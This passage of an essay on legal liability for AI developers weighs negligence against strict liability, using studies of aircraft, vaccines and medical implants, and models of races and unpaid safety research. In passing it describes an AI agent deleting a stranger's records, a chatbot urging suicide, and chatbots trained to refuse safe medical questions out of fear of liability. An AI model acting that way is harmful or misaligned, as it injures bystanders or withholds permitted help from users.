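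A victim who proves carelessness must also prove that it caused the loss. If the developer skipped a month of testing, the clinic must show that the testing would have prevented the loss. Weil considers this a major obstacle, because nobody can trace the cause of a model's behavior through its inner workings. Ramakrishnan replies that judges often relax the requirement when the carelessness is plain. In a 1962 case, a sailor fell overboard, and the captain decided not to search for him because nobody had seen him for more than five hours. Nobody could prove that a search would have saved him, but the appeals court held the defendant liable for full damages. Victims can't count on such leniency, though, so they may accept lower settlements.

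### When looking for a danger creates evidence of it

Liability can also discourage a developer from finding out how dangerous its model is. Ramakrishnan argues that a record of safety testing helps a company show it was careful, but also gives victims evidence that the model caused their injury and that the company knew it might. Evidence that the company knew of the risk can lead to punitive damages.

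An example with invented figures shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a model has a flaw that will do $10 million of expected harm. For $1 million, the developer can investigate and partly fix it, which reduces the expected harm to $4 million and saves society a net $5 million. But without the investigation, victims can prove in only 10% of cases that the model was responsible, while the investigation's records would raise this to 80%. The developer therefore expects to pay $1 million in damages if it doesn't investigate. If it does, it expects to pay $3.2 million in damages as well as the $1 million for the work. It would be better off not investigating even if the work were free.

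The best evidence that companies behave like this comes from cybersecurity. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods, draws on interviews with more than sixty people who help companies respond to cyberattacks. In an American lawsuit, a company generally does not have to give the other side its confidential communications with its lawyers or work done to prepare for litigation. Companies therefore have lawyers direct the investigation of an attack. In 2020, however, a court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an investigator's report, finding that the bank would have commissioned much the same report even without a lawsuit.

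The interviews suggest that lawyers have responded by making investigations less useful. Some tell investigators not to recommend better defenses, or limit which of the company's staff can see the findings. Increasingly, they ask for no written report. Schwarcz and Wolff add that insurers often can't learn which safeguards a company had when it was attacked, because the lawyers insurers supply sometimes don't want that recorded.

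This is good evidence that fear of lawsuits can stop companies from learning from an accident. It is weaker evidence that the same fear stops them from testing before a release, because developers also need those tests for their own engineering. AI developers publish some alarming results, such as OpenAI's report in June 2026, cited by Ramakrishnan, that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Nobody outside the companies knows what they choose not to test. Their statements to investors don't help much, judging by *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares corporate disclosures with 1,901 AI incidents. It quotes warnings that "unintended consequences, uses, or customization" of AI tools may lead to claims, but almost any technology company could give the same warning.

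Supporters of strict liability can answer that under their rule, knowing about a risk is less legally dangerous for a company. If a developer must pay whether or not it was careful, an email showing it knew of the risk doesn't determine whether it is liable, and staying ignorant is no defense. Weil adds that liability gives developers a continuing reason to look for dangers no regulator has thought of, while a company that only has to follow rules can stop looking once it has complied.

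Ramakrishnan accepts only part of this. Under strict liability, evidence that a developer knew of a risk would still expose it to punitive damages, and might lead a jury to award more for pain and suffering. Evidence of causation would become even more damaging to the developer, because a victim would have little else to prove. He gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. If it keeps the model on its own servers, its logs may contain evidence that an attacker used it, while a published copy leaves no such record. Strict liability therefore gives the developer a reason to publish the weights, which is the riskier choice. Under negligence, the developer also has to consider that a jury might find the release itself careless.

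The cybersecurity study doesn't settle this dispute, because it didn't compare the two rules. In the invented example, the developer pays whenever victims can prove causation, which suggests that the ease of proving it may matter more than the choice of rule. Europe's new disclosure rule might help victims, because a company that refuses to hand over evidence faces a presumption that its product was defective, but a court can't order a company to disclose results from a test it never ran.

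One remedy Ramakrishnan considers is making developers pay extra damages for harms they failed to investigate or disclose. In the example, an award of more than 4.2 times the loss would make investigating cheaper for the developer than not investigating. He doubts any such penalty would be enough for frontier AI, and wants the law to require developers to investigate their models' risks, with government officials or independent experts checking the work. In September 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the better tool for the time being, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. He now writes that they are emerging.

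## What product liability has done to safety and innovation

American courts made it much easier to sue manufacturers in the 1960s and 1970s, and lawsuits multiplied over the next two decades. If the standard model of accidents is right, the makers of cars, drugs and aircraft should have responded with safer products, and accident rates should have fallen faster than before. Economists have looked for this effect since the 1980s, and most haven't found it, although they could easily have missed it with the data they had.

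### Accident rates after the courts expanded liability

In an early study from 1988, George Priest, a critic of enterprise liability, compared American accident rates in the 1970s and 1980s with the growth of product liability over the same period and saw no effect on accidents. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, consider his result suggestive but note that he used rates for broad categories of accidents, including many accidents that had nothing to do with a product. If defective products caused 5% of all accidents and liability prevented a fifth of those, the total would fall by only 1%, a change too small to notice in the overall rates.

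According to the legal scholar Gary Schwartz, Priest believed that a negligence rule would control the accident rate well, and he objected to how far courts had gone beyond it.

The effects of liability are less diluted in studies of a single industry. Andrew Craig and Robert Martin separately examined small private aircraft, whose manufacturers' spending on liability claims rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. The rate of fatal accidents fell more slowly in the two decades after 1970, under strict liability, than in the two decades before. Martin was a lawyer who represented Beech Aircraft, one of the manufacturers. His comparison also assumes that safety would otherwise have kept improving at the same pace, but the easiest improvements often come first.

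Liability may even have made flying more dangerous. Nelson and Drews (2008) argue in *Strict Product Liability and Safety* that it cut sales of new small aircraft by 90%, so people kept flying old ones. They estimate that the aging of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Some buyers also switched to planes built at home from kits or plans, which crash more often. Fuel prices and interest rates also affect aircraft sales, so liability may not explain the whole decline. But something similar could happen with AI. If liability made the newest models much more expensive, some businesses would keep using an older model or download a free one that a stranger had modified.

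John Graham analyzed American road deaths from 1950 to 1988 and could detect no benefit from liability. He also studied five car safety problems in detail, including the fuel tank of the Ford Pinto, which could explode in a crash. He thought that regulators or worries about reputation would eventually have led to the improvement in every case without lawsuits, but that liability had sometimes brought it about sooner. *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2010) emphasizes that liability sometimes sped up improvements, while Polinsky and Shavell emphasize that the improvements would have come anyway. Speed matters more for AI models than for cars, because a developer may replace a model within a year. If a fix takes two years, the model may have done all its harm by then.

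### When states cut liability back

Since the mid-1980s, many American states have passed tort reforms, which are laws that limit lawsuits or damages. Because states acted at different times, economists can compare those that had just reduced liability with those that hadn't.

Rubin and Shepherd (2007), in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, estimated how eight kinds of reform affected accidental deaths other than road deaths between 1981 and 2000. They allowed for permanent differences between states, nationwide changes from year to year, and factors such as income, age and alcohol consumption. Product liability reform was associated with a 3.8% lower death rate, and caps on damages for pain and suffering with a 3.5% lower rate. Overall, the reforms were associated with about 24,000 fewer deaths. They argue that lower liability makes medicines, safety equipment and doctors cheaper and easier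 to find. It may also make potential victims more careful, and the data can't be used to separate the two effects.

The product liability result is fragile. When Rubin and Shepherd allowed each state's death rate to follow its own trend, the 3.8% reduction became an increase of about 0.1%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The states that passed these reforms may already have been getting safer. But state trends can also hide a real effect that builds up slowly, so this check doesn't rule one out. Another check, meant to account for death rates influencing which reforms a state passes, implies that product liability reform reduced accidental deaths by 27%. That is hard to believe, because falls, poisonings and drownings make up about half of these deaths and most of them probably don't involve a defective product.

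One result did hold up when Rubin and Shepherd added state trends, and it supports the incentive claim. Some states told courts to subtract from an award whatever the victim's own insurance had paid, so an injurer might owe little or nothing. Death rates were 4.7% higher in those states, or 3.6% higher with the trends included. Because the study tested eight reforms, a single clear result could be luck. Still, it is a reason for caution about Geistfeld's point that insured victims don't need paying twice. Rubin and Shepherd suggest letting the insurer pay the victim and then recover the money from the injurer, so that the victim isn't paid twice and the injurer still pays.

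Findings also differ by kind of accident and by researcher. In *Tort Reform and Motor Vehicle Deaths* (2006), Rubin and Shepherd associate the reforms of 1980 to 2000 with about 7,500 more road deaths. Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2012), in *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, find that accidental deaths fell when states cut back the rule that lets a victim collect full damages from one of several defendants. They think those who might cause accidents became more careful. This gives some support to a16z's proposal that each defendant should pay only its own share, but Rubin and Shepherd found no significant reduction from the same reform. Carvell and colleagues also show in theory that the effect depends on how the defendants' actions combine to cause the harm, so a result from ordinary accidents may not apply to an AI developer and deployer.

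State reforms are a poor test of how manufacturers behave, because a company that sells one product nationwide is unlikely to redesign it when a single state changes its law. Rubin and Shepherd acknowledge that their method misses nationwide effects. They cite a finding that in 76% of product cases involving several states, courts applied the law of a state connected with the victim. The Rhode Island bill on AI agents would have a similarly limited effect on developers, because only about one American in 300 lives there. If a model did $300 million of harm spread evenly across the country, the bill's stricter rule might cover about $1 million of it, which would hardly change how a developer trains its models.

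### Pilots who could no longer sue

Congress gave economists a cleaner test in 1994, when it barred most lawsuits against the makers of small aircraft over accidents in planes more than 18 years old. The manufacturers had sold these planes long before and no longer controlled them, so if the accident rate changed when planes passed that age, it was probably because their owners or pilots had changed their behavior.

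*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) used the age limit to measure this. Tabarrok's 2013 Marginal Revolution blog post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*, reports that the end of the manufacturer's liability was associated with a fall of about 13.6% in the probability of an accident. If an old plane had a 1% chance of an accident in a year, that chance would fall to about 0.86%. This seems to be mainly because people flew these planes somewhat less and in different ways.

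This is the kind of moral hazard that Fishback found in coal mines, and it is surprising in people whose own lives are at risk in a crash. But the study doesn't measure how liability affects the care manufacturers take when they design a new plane, because the law changed their liability for planes they had designed decades earlier.

An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it at any time, so it has much more control than the maker of an old plane. A developer that has published a model's weights is in nearly the same position as the aircraft maker. Holding it liable can't improve the copies people have already downloaded, and might make users who expect compensation less careful. The prospect of liability could still influence whether it publishes its next model, but this study includes no comparable decision.

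### Vaccines and the 1986 compensation scheme

Liability for childhood vaccines raised prices without making the product safer. Polinsky and Shavell, drawing on studies by Richard Manning, report that manufacturers of the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus faced an average of two lawsuits a year from 1978 to 1980 and 217 a year from 1985 to 1987. The vaccine stayed essentially the same throughout, but liability raised its price twentyfold, and more than a million fewer preschool children were vaccinated. Legal costs came to about five dollars for every dollar of compensation.

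Vaccine manufacturers were leaving the market, and Congress feared that lawsuits would drive out the rest. In 1986 it set up a special court program to compensate children injured by vaccines (Gigafact, *Are vaccine manufacturers in the US legally liable for side effects*, 2020). A tax on each dose pays for it. Manufacturers are not liable for unavoidable side effects if they prepared the vaccine properly and gave proper directions and warnings. In 2011 the Supreme Court widened this protection.

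Prices then fell. The trade publication Pink Sheet reported that one manufacturer, Lederle, had cut its price from $11.40 a dose in 1986 to $5.41, and that the company credited the decline in lawsuits and the new scheme. But buyers also had to pay the tax of $4.56 a dose, which the government used to compensate children, so they saved only $1.43.

The evidence that liability drove manufacturers out of the vaccine market is weaker than the evidence that it raised prices. *Vaccine Supply* (Danzon and Pereira 2011) finds that high fixed costs and fierce competition help explain why so many manufacturers left. A company that has built a vaccine factory needs large sales to recover the cost, and it may lose most of its customers at once if a rival offers a better or cheaper vaccine. Lawsuits could still have led a company that was barely covering its costs to leave.

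In the terms of the accident model, liability barely changed vaccine makers' care level because they had few safer designs to choose from. It mainly changed their activity level. AI developers have many more ways to reduce harm, such as retraining a model, restricting what it does or monitoring its use, so liability has more opportunity to improve safety.

Protecting AI developers in the same way would also weaken incentives for safety more than it did for vaccines. A flat tax per dose gives a manufacturer no reason to be careful, but vaccine makers still need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Philipson, Sun and Goldman use the vaccine scheme to argue that when a regulator already sets the level of safety, liability only adds to the price. No American regulator has to approve a frontier AI model before its release. A similar scheme for AI would therefore compensate victims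 but leave developers with little outside pressure to prevent injuries.

### Research and new products

Liability could encourage innovation as well as discourage it, since a company that pays for injuries has a reason to invent a safer product. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that among manufacturing firms, higher expected liability costs went with more innovation when those costs were low or moderate, but with less when they were very high. They estimate that, at the average level of liability in the sample, liability raised research spending relative to firm size by 15%, for example from 4% of sales to 4.6%.

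The turning point makes economic sense. A manufacturer facing $2 million a year in claims might spend $1 million on a redesign that halves them for years to come. If it faces $50 million in claims on a product that earns $10 million, it will probably withdraw the product. But the link between liability and research may not be causal, because companies with unusual new products may both do more research and attract more lawsuits.

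AI developers still seem to be well short of the turning point. Even Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement is less than 1% of the combined spending of the leading AI and cloud companies. A small startup could be much closer to the turning point. Research spending is also only a rough measure of safety, because a developer could spend the extra money on making its model more capable.

Lawsuits seem to affect new products more than underlying research. Galasso and Luo (2026), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, combined data on lawsuits with data on new products from leading makers of medical devices. After a lawsuit, both the defendant and other companies selling the same type of device became less likely to introduce new products. The study found no such decline for other types of device, and the companies kept patenting at the same pace. It doesn't show whether the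 missing products would have been good for patients, and some may have had the same flaw as the device in the lawsuit.

### Suppliers of materials and suppliers of models

The study most relevant to general-purpose AI concerns the plastics inside medical implants. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2022) examined a sudden rise in liability risk for the American companies that supplied these plastics. They compared innovation in the affected technologies with innovation elsewhere, before and after the rise. Innovation in implants fell sharply, but patenting in the plastics themselves did not change significantly.

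One would expect this pattern if implants were a small part of the suppliers' business. Suppose a chemical company earns $200,000 a year from selling a plastic to implant makers and $500 million from selling it to everyone else. If the implants bring a 1% yearly chance of a $100 million judgment, they cost the company an expected $1 million a year. It will stop selling to implant makers and keep improving the plastic for its other customers. In principle the implant makers could pay more or promise to cover the supplier's losses, but a small company's promise to pay $100 million is worth very little.

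A developer of a general-purpose model may face the same choice. Suppose a hospital startup pays it $200,000 a year for a model that helps decide which emergency patients to see first. If the developer were liable for every patient who waited too long, its cheapest response might be to ban medical uses in its terms of service. Ramakrishnan predicts that developers would react this way if they had to pay for their customers' mistakes, and the implant study is the best evidence so far that he could be right.

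The same evidence suggests that liability for downstream harms might not slow the development of frontier models much. The plastics companies kept innovating, and an AI developer could likewise keep building more capable models while refusing customers in medicine or other risky fields. That would disappoint both people who hope liability will slow a dangerous race between developers and people who want AI to reach hospitals quickly.

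The analogy is weakest where the supplier can make the final product safer. A plastics company probably can't do much about the design of a jaw implant, while an AI developer can train its model to recognize the symptoms of a stroke or to flag uncertain answers. A developer may also earn enough from medicine to make that training worthwhile. The implant study is therefore a stronger argument against making developers pay for deployers' mistakes than against making them pay for flaws in the model.

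### Whether markets and regulators are enough

Polinsky and Shavell used the safety studies to challenge product liability, at least for harm to a company's own customers. They accept that manufacturers can prevent accidents, but deny that this makes liability necessary. A company may already be careful because accidents would drive customers away or because a regulator requires it, so only the extra precautions that liability brings about count in its favor. They complain that Justice Traynor, in his famous opinion in the Coca-Cola case, did not ask whether liability would add any.

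Carmakers began fitting electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, before the law required it, partly because customers wanted it. If neither customers nor regulators understand the value of a lawnmower shield that stops flying stones, liability might lead the manufacturer to add one, although a court may not understand its value either.

Polinsky and Shavell expect liability to improve safety least for widely sold products, because journalists and regulators watch them closely. They weigh this small benefit against the legal costs, comparing the system to a cash machine that charges $100 to withdraw $100. They conclude that product liability is often not worth its cost for such products.

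Liability might still help by making prices reflect danger, but legal costs distort prices too. Suppose a product does each buyer an average of $3 of harm, and liability would add average legal costs of $1 each for the manufacturer and the buyer. If buyers think the harm is only $1.50, then without liability they treat the product as $1.50 cheaper than it really is and buy too much. With liability, the manufacturer adds $4 to the price, and buyers, who also underestimate their own legal costs by half, expect to spend another 50 cents. That total of $4.50 exceeds the harm by $1.50, so they buy too little. Under the assumptions of Polinsky and Shavell's model, these two errors cause equal losses, so liability improves buyers' choices only if they underestimate the danger by more than half. Polinsky and Shavell doubt that people are usually so wrong about widely sold products, though a teenager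 who confides in a chatbot every night might be.

Goldberg and Zipursky reply that the studies can't support such a conclusion. Research on aircraft, cars and vaccines mostly examines whether accidents fell when courts went beyond negligence or lawsuits increased. None of it examines what would happen if a family whose toaster caught fire couldn't sue at all, even if the manufacturer knew about the danger and ignored it. Aircraft and vaccines are also unusual products; a plane prone to crashing, for example, would be hard to sell under any legal rule.

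They also argue that Polinsky and Shavell hold liability to a stricter standard than its alternatives. Polinsky and Shavell's examples of market pressure include Tylenol, a painkiller that lost market share after a criminal poisoned it, not because the product was flawed. Markets can also react slowly. Faulty Firestone tires probably killed several hundred people over several years before the company recalled them. If liability and regulation do the same job, that is as good a reason to cut regulation as to cut liability.

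In 1983 George Eads and Peter Reuter interviewed executives at large manufacturers and found that product liability influenced the companies' designs more than regulation or reputation did. But the executives often couldn't tell what changes the law required. Interviews also can't show whether the resulting products caused fewer accidents.

In *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* (2010), a reply to Goldberg and Zipursky, Polinsky and Shavell say they had argued that the value of product liability depends on the product, and never proposed abolishing it for all widely sold products. They add that Goldberg and Zipursky call the case for product liability easy without considering its costs or citing any study in which it reduced accidents.

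Part of the disagreement is about which side has to prove its case. Goldberg and Zipursky think it unreasonable to discard a whole body of law because economists can't measure its effects. They also believe that people have a right to hold a manufacturer to account when its defective product injures them, whatever the effect on safety. American courts also still appeal to the older maxim that the burden should fall on those who profit from a dangerous product, as New Mexico's highest court did in a 1995 case against Beech Aircraft. Polinsky and Shavell answer that insurance weakens this kind of justice, because an insured company doesn't directly pay for the harm it does.

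On the evidence, Polinsky and Shavell are right that nobody has shown a clear fall in accidents from the expansion of product liability. But as Goldberg and Zipursky point out, this finding is a poor guide to what would happen with no liability at all. These studies don't support a developer's request for immunity from negligence claims or a legislator's promise that strict liability will make chatbots safer for their users.

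### Customers, strangers and disasters

The evidence about paying customers applies best to AI. Popular AI models attract at least as much attention as popular cars, and a business that finds a model unreliable can often switch to a competitor's. For ordinary failures that customers notice, such as a coding agent that keeps breaking their software, concern for reputation may provide most of the incentive for prevention, and liability might add legal costs greater than the value of the extra safety.

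Reputation depends on information, though, and lawsuits produce some of it. Goldberg and Zipursky warn against assuming that markets and regulators would work as well without lawsuits to expose dangers. The suit by Adam Raine's parents, for example, drew public attention to their allegation that OpenAI had rushed its safety testing. Polinsky and Shavell accept that publicity from lawsuits can matter, but expect it to matter less for widely sold products, whose problems are likely to come out anyway. That seems plausible for a car part that fails in the same way thousands of times, but less so for private conversations with a chatbot, which a reporter can't easily see.

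Polinsky and Shavell's argument also relies on regulation, which is lighter for American AI developers than for the makers of cars, drugs and planes. Those manufacturers must meet detailed safety standards, while California's Senate Bill 53 mostly requires AI developers to disclose information. By Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning, liability can contribute more when regulation is this light.

Most of the research on particular products concerns harm to people who used them, such as pilots, drivers and vaccinated children, rather than harm to strangers. Polinsky and Shavell themselves say that the case for liability is stronger when the victims aren't customers, as when an oil spill ruins fishermen or a chemical plant explodes beside people's homes. The clinic that lost its records wasn't a customer either, so a finding that liability adds little to the safety of aircraft buyers gives almost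 no reason to think it would add little to the clinic's.

Rare disasters are even harder to study. These researchers could look for changes in accident rates because fatal accidents happen every year. Suppose liability halved the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 1%. Over twenty years, the chance of seeing no catastrophe would be about 67% without liability and 82% with it. Either way, the most likely record is twenty years without a catastrophe, and an economist comparing two such records would find no difference.

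## Benefits and safety research that the developer does not capture

A serious objection to strict liability is that a company pays for all the harm it does but earns only part of the value it creates, so it may do too little of something worthwhile. For example, a plastics company that stops supplying implant makers loses a little revenue, while some patients may go without an implant. Hylton (2008), in *A Positive Theory of Strict Liability*, argues that the choice between strict liability and negligence depends partly on how far an activity's benefits, as well as its risks, fall on other people. Ramakrishnan thinks the objection is especially strong for AI models, because they have as many uses as computers or the internet.

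### A release worth $100 million

Suppose a model does $100 million of good, which includes the $20 million its developer earns after costs. It also does $30 million of harm to strangers that no reasonable precaution would prevent. Society gains $70 million from the release. But under strict liability, the developer would lose $10 million, so it would cancel the release. Under a negligence rule, it would owe nothing because it took reasonable precautions, so it would go ahead.

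Now suppose the model does only $25 million of good, while the developer still earns $20 million and strangers still suffer $30 million of harm. Releasing it leaves society $5 million worse off. Strict liability rightly deters the release, but negligence does not, unless a court would find that the release itself was careless.

More generally, let B be the total good and s the share of it that the developer keeps. Strict liability stops a worthwhile release whenever the harm is between sB and B, while negligence permits a bad one whenever the harm exceeds B. In the first example, strict liability would stop a worthwhile release for any harm between $20 million and $100 million.

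Under a negligence rule, a careful developer ignores both the harm to strangers that remains despite its care and the benefits it isn't paid for. If each came to $80 million, they would cancel out, and the developer would make the right decision by looking only at its own profit. The second factor in Hylton's theory is whether people impose similar risks on one another, as drivers do. The clinic poses no such risk to the developer, which favors strict liability, while the unpaid benefits favor negligence.

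### How much innovators keep

In the best-known estimate of s, innovators kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations, with a range of 1.3% to 3.3%. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) reached this figure by comparing productivity growth with profits in American nonfarm businesses from 1948 to 2001. Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept around 7% in the first year and that competition then eroded that share by about 20% a year. At those rates, an innovation that saves $100 million a year would bring its inventor about $7 million in extra profit in the first year and about $2.6 million five years later. Most of the rest goes to customers through lower prices.

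If Nordhaus's 2.2% estimate is taken literally, a developer that had to pay for all the harm it caused would cancel a release with $100 million of benefits and $3 million of harm, because it would capture only $2.2 million. This overstates the problem, partly because Nordhaus counted only profits above the normal return on an investment. Also, a developer that has already paid to train a model will release it if the revenue covers the remaining costs, even if it never earns that normal return.

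The other reason is that customers can pay more. They gain largely because competition holds prices down, and if every competitor has to pay for the same kind of harm, all of them can raise their prices. In the first example, if $60 million of the benefit goes to users, the developer could well collect another $10 million from them and go ahead. The problem is mainly with benefits that reach people who never buy anything, and with benefits from models that developers give away.

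AI developers may keep more or less than the average. Nordhaus notes that drug companies seem to keep a substantial part of the value of their products while they hold the patents. But information is expensive to produce and cheap to copy, so he expected companies in the internet boom to keep little. The value of technology shares rose by about $5.8 trillion between 1995 and 2000. On his assumptions, a 7% share of the gains would have justified an increase of about $410 billion. Investors in AI companies evidently hope that these companies will keep a larger share.

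### Questions a chatbot won't answer

Higher prices may keep a model on the market, but they don't give the developer any more reason to let it answer a particular question. Suppose a million people ask a chatbot for the safe dose of a common medicine. The answers are worth $2 million to them. The developer earns $100,000 from answering, because people who get useful answers are a little more likely to keep their subscriptions. A few users might misuse the information to harm themselves, and the expected harm is $500,000.

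The model's answer is worth $1.5 million to society. Under strict liability, answering costs the developer $400,000, so the developer trains the model to refuse. Under negligence, the developer can let the model answer if a court would consider that reasonable. Ramakrishnan points out that developers now have substantial control over this kind of behavior through training examples and written principles for the model.

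He has a similar worry about diagnosis. Suppose that in 1,000 difficult cases a chatbot is right 40 times when a doctor working alone would have been wrong, and misleads the doctor into a wrong diagnosis 10 times, so patients get 30 fewer wrong diagnoses overall. A strictly liable developer pays for the 10 mistakes but earns only its usual fee for the 40 successes. It might leave medicine, or sell only to businesses, since a chatbot for the general public will talk to some people who are mentally ill.

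There is little direct evidence of how often liability causes refusals. At least one developer has noticed the danger, since Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models, which Ramakrishnan quotes, contrast frank advice with "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability". But a company may also make its chatbot refuse out of concern for users or for its own reputation. OpenAI has launched a health version of ChatGPT despite the lawsuits against it, although that is weak evidence of what it would do under strict liability.

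Negligence liability can cause refusals too. A jury hears about the user who died but not about the million who got the right dose, so it may find a reasonable answer careless. Judges can limit this by dismissing some kinds of claim early. American courts have ruled, for example, that car dealers have no duty to check whether their customers have valid driver's licenses. Ramakrishnan thinks judges may need to do the same with many claims about useful information, and regards this flexibility as an advantage of negligence.

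### Subsidies and narrower rules

Bramwell would reply that a company shouldn't run a chatbot if it can't pay for the damage the chatbot causes. This is a fairly good answer when the people who benefit can pay more. It doesn't work for the medicine question, because a subscription costs the same whether or not the chatbot answers. Ramakrishnan also doubts that markets work as smoothly as this reply requires, and cites the vaccine makers that liability probably drove out of the market.

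Another reply is to combine strict liability with a subsidy, as Shavell prefers. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) suggests grants, tax credits and prizes for AI development that benefits other people. In the first example, a subsidy of $80 million would turn the developer's $10 million loss into a $70 million profit, so it would release the model. In the second, a subsidy of $5 million would still leave the developer facing a $5 million loss, so it would cancel the release. Both decisions are right because the subsidy makes the developer's profit or loss equal to society's.

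The $80 million figure is hard to estimate. Ramakrishnan isn't sure that anyone could do this even for cars, and the uses of AI models are far less predictable. To prevent refusals, the government would also have to pay more than 40 cents for each answer about a safe dose, and work out a different amount for every other kind of question. Paying the same amount for every answer would mostly reward developers for the number of answers their chatbots give.

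The government could instead pay part of the damages after an accident. Ramakrishnan argues that this would amount to a public compensation scheme, and that it would be wasteful to make victims win a lawsuit before they could claim from it. It is also not obvious why such a scheme should help only people injured by AI.

A third possibility is to limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities. This would cover a model that can design a new pathogen by itself, but not one that sends emails very efficiently, even though a criminal could use the latter to distribute malware. American courts would probably resist, because they usually apply this kind of liability to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. They also restrict it to uncommon activities, a limit Shavell found in no other country he surveyed. Legislatures could remove both obstacles.

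They would still have to decide which capabilities to include. Ramakrishnan compares three models: one that can attack critical infrastructure by itself, one that finds flaws in sophisticated code, and one that finds flaws in simple code. The risk falls gradually from the first to the last, with no natural cutoff. The same capabilities also help people defend their systems, so releasing a dangerous model could sometimes do more good than harm, and the original objection would still apply.

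Strict liability is easier to defend for clear malfunctions. Nobody benefits when an agent wipes a stranger's records or a chatbot urges someone to kill himself. Making the agent check before it deletes anything might slow it down slightly, but the delay would affect the retailer, which can say how much speed is worth to it. The developer would then face nearly all the costs and benefits of the decision. Ramakrishnan accepts that a carefully drawn rule of this kind would largely avoid his objection, though he would rather reach a similar result through his malfunction doctrine. *The Domain of Torts* makes the related argument that the form of tort liability depends on whether the injurer was seeking a private or a public benefit.

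### Research that helps competitors

Safety research also benefits people who don't pay for it, including the developer's competitors. Economists call such research a public good because one developer can use a new safety method without leaving less of it for others, and it is hard to keep the method secret for long while using it. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, concedes that liability alone can't solve this problem, although he wants liability to be the center of AI policy.

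Suppose a $10 million research project would reduce the expected harm from each of four equally large developers by $5 million. It would prevent $20 million of expected harm, so it is worth funding. If the harm falls on strangers and there is no liability, no developer has a financial reason to fund it. Under strict liability, each developer would save $5 million in damages, still less than the project's cost. A developer that funded the project alone would have a net loss of $5 million, while its three competitors would save $15 million between them.

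Keeping the research secret wouldn't help, because the developer would still save only $5 million. A company with the whole market would save $20 million and fund the project. Trout describes this as a general problem with research that a company must pay for in advance. The more competitors a company has, the less it sells and the less it gains from any improvement. The evidence from other industries is mixed. One study found that companies in more concentrated industries invested more in controlling pollution, but later work contradicted it.

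Some safety research pays for itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Trout notes that companies have refined this method extensively. The method also makes a chatbot more pleasant to use, so customers reward developers for improving it.

More exploratory work is less likely to attract such investment. Researchers are trying to understand what happens inside a model, to get useful work safely from a model they don't trust, and to design systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. These projects may help the whole industry or come to nothing. A developer that responds only to liability will value them by the damages it expects to avoid paying, which may be very little if the danger is years away or a competitor's model is more likely to cause the accident.

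### A race for customers

Customers reward a developer for fixing problems they notice, such as hallucinations, which Trout says make businesses reluctant to use AI for important work. But few customers will switch to a developer because it has made a rare catastrophe less likely, and the money it spends on doing so leaves less for staying ahead of competitors.

A race can also make caution more expensive for a company than for society. Suppose another month of testing would prevent $30 million of expected harm. The delay would cost users $5 million, because they can use a competitor's model while they wait. But some of them would never come back, so the developer would lose $50 million. The extra testing would leave society $25 million better off, but the developer $20 million worse off, even if it had to pay for all the harm its model caused.

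Most of the $50 million isn't a loss to society, because competitors gain what the developer loses. Liability makes the developer pay for the harm it does, but being careful still costs the developer more than it costs society. If OpenAI did rush its safety testing, as Adam Raine's parents allege, this kind of race would help explain why.

The pressure is probably strongest on startups that are losing money. According to Trout, they may worry less about an unlikely accident than about falling behind, which could soon drive away their investors. Overconfidence also becomes more dangerous as the number of developers grows. If each of ten well-meaning developers independently has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous model is safe, the chance that at least one makes that mistake is about 40%.

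Trout cites several signs that developers have neglected catastrophic risks. News reports describe companies rushing tests for dangerous capabilities, or doing them only after a release. OpenAI disbanded the team it had set up to work on controlling superhuman AI. In a survey of machine learning experts, 70% said that safety research should have a higher priority. This evidence suggests neglect, but it dates from 2025 or earlier, and a survey of opinions can't show how much safety spending would be efficient.

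Liability also cannot cover some of the ways a developer might contribute to a race. Weil imagines a leading developer that publishes details of how it trained a model. Slower companies catch up, and the leaders respond by taking less care. He thinks making the first developer pay for the resulting harm would be neither feasible nor appropriate. He also warns that if one country adopts tough liability rules, development may move to another. Treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments might help.

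### Paying for what liability leaves out

The four developers in the research example could share the cost. Each would pay $2.5 million and save $5 million. But each would do better still if the other three paid, so a voluntary agreement may collapse.

After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 damaged the reputation of every American company that ran a nuclear reactor, the companies set up an institute that inspects plants, conducts research and shares good practice. Trout considers it unusually effective, but adds that it depends on federal regulators, who can take away a company's license. AI developers have less reason to cooperate until an accident hurts them all or a government threatens to step in. Insurers could also pay for shared research.

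Public money avoids the need for an agreement. Weil suggests prizes and other subsidies, and sees a continuing role for private philanthropy. In the example, a grant of a little over $5 million would persuade one developer to do the research, and the government could require it to publish the results. Liability would still be useful, because it would give the other three a reason to adopt the new method. A prize works best when judges can recognize success, as they could with a test that reliably detects a known kind of deception. Grants are probably better for more open-ended research.

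Grants and prizes would not slow a race between developers, but a law requiring all of them to do the extra month of testing could, because no company would lose customers to a competitor that skipped it. The law would have to cover foreign competitors that sell in the same market, and regulators would need to know which tests are worth a month's delay.

Ramakrishnan suggests penalizing a developer that causes a catastrophe after failing to use a precaution that might have prevented it and that a comparable company had adopted. The developer would owe extra damages, and its directors could be personally liable. Regulators wouldn't have to invent the precaution. The penalty would give developers a strong reason to copy each other's safety methods, but somebody would still have to pay for discovering new ones.

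## When the damages exceed what the company can pay

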